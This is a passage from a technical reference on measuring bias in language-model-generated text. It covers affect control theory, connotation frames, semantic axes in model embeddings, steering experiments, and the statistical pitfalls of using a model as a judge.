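Their name for this equation, the actor's activity, is almost certainly a mistake. The equation has no term for the actor's own activity, and a more active behaviour lowers the result. Its weights closely match those that Robinson and colleagues give for evaluation, so it is labelled as evaluation above.

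The published profile of *shout at* is (−1.08, 0.85, 1.89), meaning fairly bad, somewhat strong and very active. Mostafavi and Porter use their own ratings of *nurse* and *patient* and get −0.65 for the nurse who shouts. The comparison of the two sentences here uses 2.5 and 1.9 for the nurse's evaluation and potency, and 1.0 and −1.0 for the patient's. The 1.9 comes from the 2015 American survey, and the other three are invented.

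| Part of the equation | Nurse shouts at patient | Patient shouts at nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| Actor's own evaluation | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Ratings of *shout at* | −0.66 | −0.66 |
| Object's own ratings | −0.03 | 0.19 |
| Behaviour's evaluation × object's | −0.13 | −0.32 |
| Other products | −0.44 | −0.04 |
| **How good the actor seems** | **−0.50** | **−0.69** |

(The entries are rounded, so the columns do not add up exactly.) The patient ends up looking slightly worse than the nurse, partly because shouting at a well-liked person is judged more harshly. But the nurse starts with a higher evaluation and drops by 3.0 points, while the patient drops by 1.7.

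The auditor needs the equations for the object to find out how the nurse comes across when the patient shouts at the nurse. Mostafavi and Porter expect the person being shouted at to seem less powerful. The nurse would then seem bad when shouting and weak when shouted at, a difference that averaging the word ratings can't show.

### Deflection

The theory's summary figure is the deflection, the total gap between the stored profiles and the impressions. It adds up nine squared differences:

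deflection = Σ (impression − stored rating)²

with three terms each for the actor, the behaviour and the object. In the shouting example, the actor's evaluation alone contributes about 9.0 when the nurse shouts and 2.8 when the patient does.

This is the square of an ordinary distance. Robinson and colleagues use the squared version, as does *Affect Control Processes* (2013), which builds the theory into a model of interacting computer agents. Mostafavi and Porter define deflection as the distance itself, so anyone comparing figures from different papers has to check which definition each paper uses.

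In Robinson and colleagues' examples, "employee corrects boss" has a deflection of 2.0, which makes it slightly unexpected. "Nurse abandons patient" has a deflection of 19.0, and nothing the nurse did later could fully repair it. The theory's central claim is that people act to keep deflection low and, when they can't, revise their view of what happened. Solving the equations gives the revision that fits best. An actor who abandons a patient fits *malcontent* better than *nurse*. If the actor must stay a nurse, the best-fitting victim would need an activity rating of 5.85 on a scale that stops at 4.3. The nearest real identities are *outlaw*, *gangster* and *mobster*.

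Deflection would be a poor bias score because it is low whenever characters behave as the survey respondents expect, even if those expectations are stereotypes. If the respondents see secretaries as weak, a secretary who obeys produces less deflection than one who takes charge. Like D, deflection has no direction, so a criminal who rescues someone and a nurse who abandons someone could score equally high. An auditor would learn more from the impressions themselves, by comparing how good, strong and active the characters from each group seem after the events the model wrote for them.

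### Adjectives

Recommendation letters contain plenty of description as well as events, and the theory has separate equations for an adjective attached to a role. Mostafavi, Porter and Robinson (2022), in *Using Context-Dependent Embedding to Derive Fundamental Sentiments*, print them. For evaluation and potency, with M for the modifier and I for the identity,

evaluation = −0.17 + 0.62Mₑ − 0.14Mₚ − 0.18Mₐ + 0.50Iₑ

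potency = −0.18 − 0.11Mₑ + 0.63Mₚ + 0.56Iₚ + 0.07Iₐ

The survey profile of *judge* is (1.15, 2.53, −0.22) for evaluation, potency and activity, and a model's estimate for *happy* in one sentence is (2.09, 2.12, 0.54). For *happy judge*, the equations give 1.31 for evaluation and 2.33 for potency. A happy judge seems slightly weaker than a judge with no adjective because *happy* has high potency but less than *judge*, and the result falls between the two.

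A simple average of the two words' ratings gives 1.62 and 2.33, which is right for potency here but 0.3 too high for evaluation. Averaging is therefore a tolerable shortcut for some descriptions. The large errors come from sentences in which one person acts on another.

### Verbs that give or take away power

Connotation frames are a simpler tool for such sentences. Hannah Rashkin, Sameer Singh and Yejin Choi introduced them in 2016 to record what a verb implies about the people involved. In "the firefighter rescued the boy", an example from *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020), the verb implies that the firefighter has more power than the boy. An analyst can get this from the frame for *rescue* without separate ratings for "firefighter" and "boy".

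Power in this sense is a comparison between two people, while agency is one person's control over their own actions and decisions. *Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019), which used the frames to study news coverage of the #MeToo movement, shows that someone can have high agency but less power than another person. In "she amuses him", she has high agency, but he has more power. An audit that counted only active verbs would miss this difference in power.

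The best-known agency list, which Maarten Sap and colleagues published in 2017, covers nearly 2,000 verbs. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) gives *search*, *attack* and *praise* as examples of verbs whose subjects have high agency, and *wait*, *doubt* and *need* as examples of verbs whose subjects have low agency. The labels have no degrees, so that study scored a group by the fraction of its verbs that carry high agency. If men were the subjects of 200 verbs in a set of generated letters, 140 of them high in agency, and women were the subjects of 200 verbs, 110 of them high in agency, men would score 0.70 and women 0.55.

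*Attack* and *praise* count equally toward agency, although one is hostile and the other kind. This is useful because it keeps agency separate from evaluation. Agency separates Osgood's other two dimensions, potency and activity, less clearly, since an active decision-maker is both strong and active. Power matches potency more closely than agency does.

The method suits the example of the two clinic managers from the start of this reference. The manager who "persuaded the board" is the subject of a verb of influence, while the one who "was grateful when the board agreed" only responds to the board's decision. Counting verbs across a few hundred biographies would detect that pattern, even if every adjective in them was flattering.

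Researchers have used the frames on many kinds of human writing. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026), which applies them to Wikipedia's articles about wars, reports that Sap and colleagues found female characters in film scripts often had less agency and power than male ones. The same count works on stories and letters that a model has written. Matched prompts make the comparison cleaner than it can be with films, because male and female film characters have different plots.

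The labels are weakened by the fact that Sap's raters judged only bare patterns such as "X rescues Y". *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* instead had people judge 300 verbs in English, Spanish and Russian, each in three full contexts from newspaper articles. The study takes the opposite view of disagreement to Heise, holding that connotation is subjective and that very high agreement would suggest the researchers had made the task too simple. It also treats the grammatical subject as an approximation of the person acting. This fails for passive sentences such as "the boy was rescued by the firefighter", so software has to identify them and swap the roles.

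### Ratings for new words

The equations work only for words that someone has rated. Most dictionaries of these ratings have only 1,000 to 2,000 words, so a generated letter will soon contain a word that isn't in them. Mostafavi and colleagues estimate that rating 5,000 words takes over 125,000 ratings and 400 hours of respondents' time.

Their solution uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They combined words from a dictionary of 929 identities, 814 behaviours and 660 modifiers into invented sentences such as "happy employee greets bossy employer". They then trained BERT to read a sentence and output the dictionary's profiles for all five words, 15 numbers in all. The model can use the sentence to determine each word's role, which affects its ratings. *Judge*, for example, scores 1.15 on evaluation as a person and −1.83 as something one does to somebody. Older methods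 give each word a single vector, so they cannot distinguish the two uses.

Mostafavi and colleagues tested the model on 360 words left out of its training. The table shows how well its estimates correlated with the human ratings. It also shows how well an older 2002–3 survey of Indiana students correlated with the same dictionary on the words the two share.

| Type of word | Source | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
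|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identities | BERT | .89 | .81 | .68 |
| Identities | Older survey | .96 | .90 | .81 |
| Behaviours | BERT | .87 | .80 | .79 |
| Behaviours | Older survey | .97 | .80 | .67 |
| Modifiers | BERT | .94 | .91 | .87 |
| Modifiers | Older survey | .97 | .92 | .86 |

They conclude that the model does about as well as a new survey. That is fair for modifiers and for the potency and activity of behaviours. For identities, the words that name kinds of people, the older survey is clearly better on all three dimensions. The model's average error on an identity's potency is 0.57, about half the gap between *doctor* and *nurse* in the 2015 survey. Errors of that size partly cancel over hundreds of words, but a single estimate for a new job title or group label is not very reliable.

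The model's error on *jeweler* is typical. People rated the word (0.79, 0.49, −0.63), and the model's average over 385 sentences was (1.33, 1.00, 0.04). The model's evaluation estimates ranged from 0.61 to 2.02, while those of 61 human raters ranged from −0.7 to 3.6. The spread of the model's estimates across sentences therefore understates how much people disagree.

A newer shortcut is to prompt a chatbot for the ratings. In *Affective connotations according to LLMs*, Combs, Dametto and colleagues (2025) tried this with GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 in English, French and German. The models' ratings correlated strongly with human ratings but tended to be too extreme. This would distort deflection in particular, because squaring magnifies exaggerated differences.

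Neither shortcut replaces the equations. The BERT model learned to output a word's stored profile regardless of the rest of the sentence. Its evaluation of *fight* averaged −2.07 over 300 invented sentences, with a standard deviation of only 0.12, so the rating barely changed with who was fighting whom.

### Do the equations fit generated text?

The equations are based on ratings of short, made-up events and have no term for negation. "The nurse did not shout at the patient" reduces to the same actor, behaviour and object as "the nurse shouted at the patient", so both get the same score. In "the patient claimed that the nurse had shouted", the writer reports an accusation without endorsing it, but software that extracts events may count the shouting as fact. In the ironic sentence "the nurse very kindly shouted at the patient", the adverb would improve the nurse's score. An auditor could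 remove negated and quoted events before scoring. Irony is harder to detect, though it should be rare in letters of recommendation.

Many ordinary sentences don't fit the grammar. The core equations require a person as the object, so they don't work for "Emily reorganised the warehouse". Researchers have estimated further equations for settings and for things people do to themselves, but these don't cover sentences about budgets, deadlines and stock, which make up much of a work reference.

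Researchers can extend the method to longer texts, at least stories, by feeding the impressions from each event into the next. Mostafavi and colleagues do this for five events involving an employee and a bossy employer. The employer's evaluation starts negative, rises after two polite exchanges and drops back when the employer argues. But errors would also carry forward, and a simulation of five tidy events is weak support for using the method on a ten-page story.

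The auditor must also choose which stored profile to give the person in the text. The survey's profile for *woman* or *immigrant* would bring the respondents' feelings about the group into the score, just as a visible name does with human readers. Giving everyone the same neutral profile, such as that of *person*, avoids this. Any difference between the groups' scores then comes from what they do in the model's text and what others do to them.

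No published audit seems to have calculated deflection for text written by a language model. Most work combining affect control theory with conversational software has had other aims. *Generating Emotionally Aligned Responses in Dialogues using Affect Control Theory* (2020) used the theory to choose the emotional tone of a dialogue system's replies, and Lithoxoidou, Eleftherakis and Votis (2025) used it in work on matching sentiment in a virtual agent that runs on ChatGPT.

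The closest thing to an audit tests how models respond to events they read about. Tak (2025), in *How Language Models Form Social Impressions (and what that reveals)*, summarises a study with three collaborators that generated nearly 26,000 artificial events and compared models' impressions of them with the theory's predictions. The study, *Impact of LLM Alignment on Impression Formation in Social Interactions*, focused on impressions of gender and tested GPT-4 and several Llama 3 models, all now old. The actor's identity overwhelmingly determined the models' impressions, regardless of what the actor did or to whom. Training the models to follow human preferences shifted the results, but not consistently toward the theory's predictions.

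That study used a set of equations as its standard of comparison, rather than new human ratings of the same events, so errors in the equations could explain some of the disagreement. They probably don't explain all of it, because the equations are derived from human ratings and give the behaviour about as much weight as the actor. A judge model with this tendency would still rate the nurse as a good person after the shouting, whereas the equation gives the nurse a rating of −0.50.

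## Do language models organise meaning along the same dimensions?

Evaluation, potency and activity scores summarise human ratings well because those ratings mostly vary along these three dimensions. A language model's associations might vary along others. Suppose a model tends to describe one group as colourful and another as plain, without making either sound better, stronger or more active. Readers would notice the difference, but the three scores would be nearly the same for both groups. Using a model as the rater, or deriving ratings for new words from its vectors, also assumes that the model's associations resemble people's.

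Researchers can check this with semantic axes. A semantic axis is a direction in the model's vector space that runs from one pole of an adjective pair to the other, such as from *cruel* to *kind*. A word's position along the axis serves as its rating, much as in the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). With enough axes, a researcher can analyse these ratings as Osgood analysed his students' answers.

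### Word vectors in the Gemma models

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, did this for three sizes of Google's open Gemma 3 model, with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their human ratings come from a recent survey that repeats the 1958 atlas of 360 words and adds new scales. The 1,750 respondents roughly matched the US population, and each word averaged 24 ratings per scale. The study uses 301 of the words and 28 of the scales, leaving out words that the models split into pieces and scales that nearly duplicated others, had very noisy ratings or lacked enough usable antonyms.

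The vectors come from the model's embedding matrix, a table that holds a starting vector for each word. For each scale, the researchers chose ten antonym pairs, such as *good* and *bad* or *great* and *awful*. They subtracted one vector in each pair from the other, scaled the difference to length 1 and averaged the ten results:

d = (1/10) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻) / |a⁺ − a⁻|

Using ten pairs reduces the effect of any one pair's quirks, such as *hard* meaning difficult as well as firm. A word's score on the scale is the cosine of the angle between its vector and d.

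The correlations between these scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Kozlowski and colleagues consider this a strong match, given how noisy subjective ratings are. That seems generous at the lower end, where an axis accounts for only 9% of the variation in the human ratings. Noise probably explains little of the shortfall, because averages over this many raters are very stable, as the 1958 atlas showed.

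The relations between scales matched the survey better than the scores of individual words did. If people who call something soft also tend to call it kind, the two axes tend to be correlated in the model too. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the correlations between scales matched those in the survey with a correlation of .82.

The study counts the dimensions using principal component analysis. Like factor analysis, this method finds the direction that captures the most variation, then repeats the search on the variation that remains. Each new direction, or component, is at right angles to the earlier ones. If two equally variable scales correlate at .8, the first component captures 90% of their variance, so one score can nearly replace two. It would capture only half if the scales were uncorrelated.

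The first three components captured 40 to 55% of the variance in the models' vectors. This is much more than the roughly 11% expected if the 28 scales were unrelated, but less than they capture in the survey ratings. The components also differ in meaning between the models and the survey.

| Component | In the survey | In the Gemma models |
|---|---|---|
| First | bad–good, sick–healthy | bad–good |
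| Second | passive–active, slow–fast; *lazy* and *soft* against *sword* and *army* | blank–colorful, bland–savory; *plain* and *slow* against *spicy* and *fiery* |
| Third | *plain*, *chair* and *box* against *tornado*, *child* and *puppies* | excited–calm, fast–slow; *calm* and *slow* against *rapid* and *danger* |

Kozlowski and colleagues identify the survey's components as evaluation, potency and activity. The potency label fits the second component only loosely, because the scales that load most heavily on it are about activity. They base the name on the words at the component's extremes, which suggest weakness and power.

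In the models, the first component is clearly evaluation and the third is roughly activity. In all three model sizes, the second is closer to what the researchers call "vibrancy" than to potency. So the difference between the colourful group and the plain group is a realistic worry. The models still have a usable strong–weak axis, but strength is not one of the three main ways their word vectors differ. Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters showed similar patterns, with somewhat weaker links to the human ratings.

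### Hidden states

A model takes its initial vectors from the embedding matrix and passes them through dozens of layers, each of which adjusts them in light of the surrounding words. The adjusted vectors are called hidden states. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) repeated the comparison on the hidden states of two of Meta's Llama models, with 3 and 70 billion parameters, using all 360 words and 32 scales.

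They gave each model four short prompts about every word, such as one asking what the model associates with it, and averaged the hidden states from a layer 30% of the way through the small model and halfway through the large one. They again built each axis from ten antonym pairs. The correlations with human ratings ranged from just over .3 to more than .8, slightly higher than for the word vectors in the earlier study.

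The first three components captured more than 70% of the variance in the words' positions on the 32 axes. In a stricter analysis, based only on how far the axes themselves point in shared directions, the first three components captured over 45% of the variance in the small model and over 33% in the large one, compared with about 9% if the axes were unrelated. Three scores may therefore lose more information in larger models, although two Llama models are too few to establish a trend.

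The first component again matched evaluation in the survey. The second and third matched poorly when compared one at a time, but the three together spanned a similar space. This can happen when one set of axes is rotated relative to the other. If one of two maps of the same town is turned by 30 degrees, their coordinates no longer match, but the maps line up again once it is turned back.

Canonical correlation analysis aligns the model's three components with the survey's three. It finds the weighted mix of each set that correlates most strongly with a mix of the other, then a second pair of mixes uncorrelated with the first, and then a third. All three correlations were high, and two Qwen3 models gave similar results. Because the method selects the best match, some agreement will occur by chance. With 32 axes and three components on each side, the first correlation would typically be around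 .45 even if the two sets were unrelated. The third would be close to zero, so a high third correlation is better evidence that the sets are related.

This result supports an auditor's use of three dimensions to score text, since the model's three strongest components capture most of what evaluation, potency and activity distinguish. It gives no reason to think that strong–weak is a natural axis for the model. The three-dimensional space can be right even if its axes could be chosen and named differently, as with the rotated axes that Dodds and colleagues proposed.

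### Activity and potency are harder to find

Several studies of emotion in language models also find evaluation more easily than the other dimensions. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) ran 205,200 short stories about 171 emotions through six Gemma 2 models and averaged the hidden states for each emotion. The first component of these averages tracked human valence ratings in all six models. The second tracked arousal, but less closely and less consistently. Hollowell was reproducing Anthropic's earlier work on its own closed model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had found correlations of .81 for valence and .66 for arousal.

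*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) built axes from a model's own ratings of 27 emotions and tested them on 44,728 ordinary words. The valence axis generalised well to these words, but the arousal axis hardly did. *Emo-H2A* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) built axes from the most extreme words in a norm lexicon to control a robot's face. Dominance was the dimension that matched human ratings worst in all six models tested.

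| Study | Vectors | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollowell | Six Gemma 2 models | .71–.78 | .36–.67 | Not measured |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | .71 | .23 | Not measured |
| Liu and colleagues | Six open models of up to 8 billion parameters | .76–.84 | .65–.83 | .57–.71 |

The rows are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues started from human ratings, which probably helps explain their better results for arousal. Hollowell compared 45 emotions, a narrow set of concepts, and the human studies showed that narrow sets can rearrange the dimensions. But the dimensions rank in the same order as they do for human raters, with evaluation the easiest to measure.

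A high correlation for dominance can also be misleading. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) fitted a dominance axis in the older GloVe vectors that reached a correlation of .67, compared with .73 for valence and .58 for arousal. The words at its strong end included *wonderful*, *fantastic* and *exceptional*, and those at its weak end included *cholera* and *ghastly*. Valence and dominance overlap so much in the ratings used to fit the axis that an axis measuring only valence could have scored just as well.

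### Pushing a word along an axis

Overlap between axes matters little unless it affects a model's answers. Both Kozlowski studies tested for this effect using steering, which means changing a model's internal vectors while it runs and observing the result.

In the 2025 study, the researchers shifted a word's vector along one axis by about a third of the vector's length. They then asked the model which of two opposite adjectives it associated more with the word, and recorded the probability of each answer. When they shifted *winter* toward *beautiful*, for example, the model became more likely to associate it with *kind*. The follow-up did the same to hidden states, but only at the word's own positions, so that the shift did not act directly on the answer.

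Geometry predicts how large these side effects should be. Moving a point a distance s along one axis changes its position on another by

s × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two axes. If the cosine is 0.3, a push of 0.33 along beautiful–ugly also moves the word by about 0.10 along kind–cruel. At right angles there is no side effect. That much is true by definition for the vectors, but the models' answers did not have to follow. They did: the closer two axes were in direction, the more a push along one moved the ratings on the other. In the smallest Gemma model, the most closely aligned pairs shifted by about 10 percentage points.

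The side effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in the small one. But Kozlowski and Boutyline point out that the larger model's answers also moved only about a tenth as far on the axis they were pushing. It may just be harder to push, with its qualities equally entangled.

### Is a potency gap partly an evaluation gap?

If a model's evaluation and potency axes overlap in this way, a group that the model describes less favourably may also score as weaker, even if the model does not separately associate the group with weakness. An auditor who reports gaps on both axes may have counted some of the same difference twice.

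The usual check is to partial evaluation out, which means estimating the potency gap between texts that are equally favourable. In the regression for potency described earlier, the auditor adds each letter's evaluation score, E, as another predictor:

potency = μ + β·g + γ·E + (terms for prompts, readers and letters)

As before, g marks the group. The slope γ shows how much stronger a person seems, within a group, when a letter is one point more favourable. The adjusted gap is then roughly

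β = (potency gap) − γ × (evaluation gap)

Suppose B's letters are 0.8 lower on evaluation and 0.9 lower on potency, and γ is 0.5 (all invented numbers). From the difference in evaluation, we would expect a potency gap of −0.4, so −0.5 remains. In the earlier example, B's letters were 0.1 higher on evaluation and 0.9 lower on potency. The same slope gives an adjusted gap of −0.95, so the difference in evaluation can't explain any of the potency gap.

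Errors in the ratings can make the correction too small or too large. If only 80% of the variation in the evaluation scores is real, a true slope of 0.5 will be estimated as 0.4, and the adjusted gap in the first example will be −0.58 instead of −0.5. If the same readers rate both dimensions, their general liking for a letter may affect both ratings and make the slope too steep. Having separate readers rate evaluation and potency avoids the second problem.

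A straight-line correction also works badly for activity. Sun and colleagues set their valence and arousal axes at right angles, so steering along one should not change the other. Yet a model's arousal score rose by 0.49 on a five-point scale when they steered its writing toward pleasantness, and by 0.22 when they steered it toward unpleasantness, because strong feelings of either kind are exciting. An auditor who wants to remove evaluation (E) from an activity gap should therefore include both E and E² in the regression.

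Adjusting the potency gap for evaluation can remove too much, even when the adjustment is well measured. A letter may make someone seem less good *because* it makes them seem weak, so part of the evaluation gap may result from the potency gap. Some evidence suggests that the overlap between the two dimensions is part of what the words mean. When Kozlowski and colleagues applied whitening, which removes correlations between directions in the vector space, the average match with human ratings fell by about 20%. The adjusted gap is best read as the part of the potency gap that evaluation can't account for, and an audit should report it beside the raw gap.

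### Warmth and competence

The Kozlowski studies mostly use ordinary words like *army*, *winter* and *puppies*, so their results may not carry over to words for social groups. Joseph and Morgan (2020) compared older word embeddings with surveys of beliefs about kinds of people on 17 dimensions. The embeddings matched the surveys closely on average, but much better for gender than for race.

Researchers studying social groups in newer models mostly look for warmth and competence, which correspond loosely to evaluation and potency. Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, built both axes in twelve open models from lists of words that psychologists had classed as high or low in warmth or competence. They tested the axes by using them to classify further words as high or low. Accuracy was 66 to 84% in most models. The exception was the small GPT-Neo, where accuracy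 for competence was 33%, but this rose to 71% when they moved the dividing line from zero to the average score.

They then compared 100 names common among women with 100 common among men. The women's names lay significantly closer to warmth in all twelve models, and the men's names lay significantly closer to competence in ten. OLMo showed no significant difference in competence, and GPT-Neo placed women's names higher on both warmth and competence.

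Splitting the two dimensions into parts is more informative about potency. Men's names scored significantly higher on ability in nine models, but on agency in only seven. They scored higher on status in six. Agency runs from *helpless* and *submission* to *autonomous* and *resolute*. Agency and status are the parts closest to potency, so a competence score probably overstates how consistently these models associate men with strength.

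Wu, Li and Xue (2026), in *SCoUT*, started from the model's answers. They asked models which of two groups was warmer or more competent, for pairs drawn from 98 groups such as doctors, housekeepers and criminals. From the answers they estimated a score u for each group, using a formula that Thurstone had devised in 1927:

P(group i beats group j) = Φ[(uᵢ − uⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)]

The σ terms allow for inconsistent answers, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If two groups have equal scores, each wins half the time. For Llama and Qwen models of about 70 billion parameters, the scores correctly predicted at least 93% of held-out comparisons.

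The researchers next looked for these scores inside a Llama model, in its attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. The best heads tracked warmth at .83 and competence at .90. Those figures overstate how well the method works, because they come from the best of thousands of heads. A better test used descriptive words that the researchers had not used to fit the predictions. The heads still separated high-scoring words from low-scoring ones, but the gap was about twice as large for warmth as for competence (0.081 against 0.038).

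Steering these heads changed what the model wrote. In reviews of professors, steering toward warmth raised an automatic score for communal language (caring, helpful and so on) from about 58 to 87, and steering away from it lowered the score to 40. Only reviews of Hispanic men broke this pattern, with scores that rose in both directions. For competence, the study gives only example texts, such as one in which an intern becomes more confident when presenting a talk.

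Deas and McKeown (2025) found in *Artificial Impressions* that models also form something like an impression of the person writing to them. Simple classifiers applied to the hidden states of three open models could distinguish messages that suggested a warm writer from those that suggested a cold one, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 75 to 90 out of 100. The scores for competence were 75 to 85.

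Still, two or three dimensions may not be enough to describe a stereotype. Deas and McKeown cite a finding that warmth and competence account for 54 to 63% of the variance in stereotypes that language models generate. *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that it takes about 14 dimensions, including health, family and geography, to cover 80 to 95% of the stereotypes people freely give. If a model repeatedly associated one group with illness and another with holidays abroad, evaluation, potency and activity would capture only part of that bias.

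### From vectors to text

Nearly all this evidence comes from open models, many of them small. The strongest models are closed and may organise words differently. Even in open models, bias in the vectors may not appear in the text they generate, as the comparisons of WEAT scores with behaviour showed. Schuster and colleagues say that their profiles can't replace tests on a specific task.

One difficulty is that the layer where an association is easiest to read may not be the layer where it most affects the output. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that stereotypes were most readable in the middle layers of three models, while their estimated influence on the answer peaked near the final layer. The two peaks were 36 to 53% of the model's depth apart.

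*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) gives the clearest example of bias in a model's vectors that does not appear in its behaviour. The researchers gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or white Americans. The model approved both groups at the same rate, although the difference between its hidden states for the two groups grew through nearly all its layers. By amplifying this difference in the middle layers, the researchers could reverse almost all of the model's decisions, but mainly when they pushed in one direction.

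## What goes wrong when a model is the rater?

Osgood averaged ratings from many people. Using a judge model in place of readers could cut the work of his 100 students to minutes, but asking one model the same question repeatedly doesn't add other points of view. Models also have their own patterns in how they use a scale, and their answers can change with the wording of the prompt.

### A thousand answers from one rater

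If an auditor has one model rate a letter 1,000 times, the results are not equivalent to marks from 1,000 different readers, even though the variation makes them look similar. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to using language models in psychology, explains that even if the answers are independent draws from the model's range of possible answers, they all come from the same parameters and the same training.

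Suppose raters' lasting views of a letter's potency differ with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each mark also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 (both invented). The average of 30 people's marks then has a standard error of

√[(0.5² + 0.5²)/30] ≈ 0.13

Suppose also that the model's view is as far from the human average as a typical person's. The average of 1,000 answers from the model will typically be off by

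√(0.5² + 0.5²/1000) ≈ 0.50

because repetition removes only the noise. Thirty people give a much better estimate. An analyst who counted the 1,000 answers as separate raters would report a standard error of about 0.02, which is far too confident.

The same mistake can occur when a judge rates many letters several times each. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the usual correction from survey sampling, called the design effect:

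design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

where n is the number of ratings per letter and ρ is the correlation between ratings of the same letter. Dividing the total number of ratings by the design effect gives the number of independent ratings they are worth. If a judge rates 400 letters 50 times each and ρ is 0.8, the design effect is 40.2, and the 20,000 ratings are worth about 500. Error bars that ignore this are too narrow by a factor of √40.2, or about 6.

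*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models flatter or agree with users, reports that its own statistics treated responses to the same prompt as independent. The audit collected 8,830 responses by using the same 350 prompts with eight models and three safety settings. The correlation within prompts was only 0.171, but the design effect was 5.15, so the responses were worth about 1,716 independent ones and the published error bars were about 2.3 times too narrow. The main results held in a reanalysis by prompt. The statistical appendix to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that this mistake changes only the apparent precision of an estimate and not the estimate itself, which makes it hard to notice.

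To avoid counting repeated ratings as independent observations, the auditor can average the ratings of each letter and treat the average as one observation, keeping letters from the same prompt together as described earlier. The scores still come from one judge. Giving the model personas, as the Straattaal study did, varies the prompt but does not add independent raters. Other models would add independent raters, but few audits use enough of them for ordinary significance tests. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50 independent clusters and warns that with 11 to 20 models, tests meant to give false positives 5% of the time give them 8 to 12% of the time.

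### How much do models differ as raters?

How much the choice of judge matters depends on how far models disagree. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, measured this with ten open models of 14 to 235 billion parameters. Each model rated 107,083 words five times on each of 14 scales from published studies of human raters, for a total of 74.9 million ratings. Because every model rated every word on every scale, Kriegmair and Wulff could split each rating into parts:

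y(i, j, k) = μ + τ(i) + β(j) + ι(i, j) + ε(i, j, k)

Here y is the *k*-th rating of word *i* by model *j*, and μ is the average of all ratings on the scale. τ is the part of the word's rating that the models share. β is the model's offset, which is positive if it rates everything high. ι is the model's deviation on that word, and ε is the noise between repeated answers.

Suppose the average rating on a strong–weak scale is 0.2, and the models agree in rating *nurse* 0.5 higher. One model rates everything 0.3 too low and *nurse* a further 0.4 too low. Its ratings of *nurse* will average 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0, apart from noise. When an auditor uses this model to compare *nurse* with *doctor*, the offset of −0.3 cancels because it affects both words, but the deviation of −0.4 remains. Drawing more ratings from the model reduces the noise without removing this deviation.

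The deviations accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, but this share varied greatly between scales. The square root of a scale's share gives the size of a typical deviation, in standard deviations of all the ratings on that scale.

| Scale | Share of variance from deviations | Typical deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 4.8% | 0.22 |
| Arousal | 22.6% | 0.48 |
| Gender association | 34.0% | 0.58 |

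Kriegmair and Wulff also simulated ratings by models with no deviations, and the analysis attributed less than 0.033% of the variance to deviations. The deviations found in real models are therefore not a by-product of the method. On average, shared judgement accounted for 32.1% of the variance, and offsets and noise accounted for about half.

So one model can substitute fairly well for another when rating evaluation, but not when rating activity. The figure for arousal may be inflated, because the prompt told the model to rate how it *felt* while reading each word, from 1 for excited to 9 for calm, whereas the valence prompts only asked how positive or negative the word was. Any model that treated high numbers as high arousal would have produced reversed ratings, which the analysis would count as deviations. None of the 14 scales measured dominance or potency, so the study doesn't show how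 much the choice of model matters for the strong–weak scale. Gender association, rated from very feminine to very masculine, depended most on the model, so an audit that used a single model to sort words into masculine and feminine would provide weak evidence.

A model's deviations on one scale were also easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 scales than from another model's deviations. Its own deviations explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much of the variance. A judge that is wrong about a word's evaluation may therefore make a related mistake about its activity, and both errors would go into the distance D.

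The models' average correlations with human ratings across the 14 scales ranged from 0.48 to 0.67. Agreement between models cannot replace this comparison with people, because a mistake that all ten models share would appear in the equation as shared judgement.

### Response style and self-rating

Two judges can rank texts in the same order but use different parts of the scale. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) asked 97 people and three models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 2) to rate how society sees seven groups, including women, gay men and nonbinary people, on words for warmth and competence. On a scale from 1 to 5, the human averages for the groups lay between 2 and 4, and the models' averages between 3 and 4. GPT and Llama largely kept the human pattern of differences between groups, but Gemini did not.

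The models' scores covered a narrower range than people's, which could reflect milder stereotypes or, equally, a response style. By contrast, Combs and colleagues found that chatbots' ratings of single words were too extreme, so no single correction will suit every rater and task.

Ostrow and Lopez also had to leave negative words out of the models' scales, because the models often refused to rate social groups on them. This is a problem for the semantic differential, since every evaluation scale has a negative end. If a model refuses more often for one group than for another, the missing answers can distort the comparison. Newer models may refuse less often, as may a judge model that rates letters with the group hidden, but an audit should still report refusals for each group.

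A model may also be a poor judge of its own writing. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, tested this by having Claude Haiku 4.5 write 345 answers to survey questions, each meant to express a particular rating from 1 to 5. The same model then rated the answers, as did a reference method that turns each answer into a vector and compares it with prewritten statements for the five points of the scale. The variance of the model's errors was 0.21, about a quarter of the reference method's 0.87.

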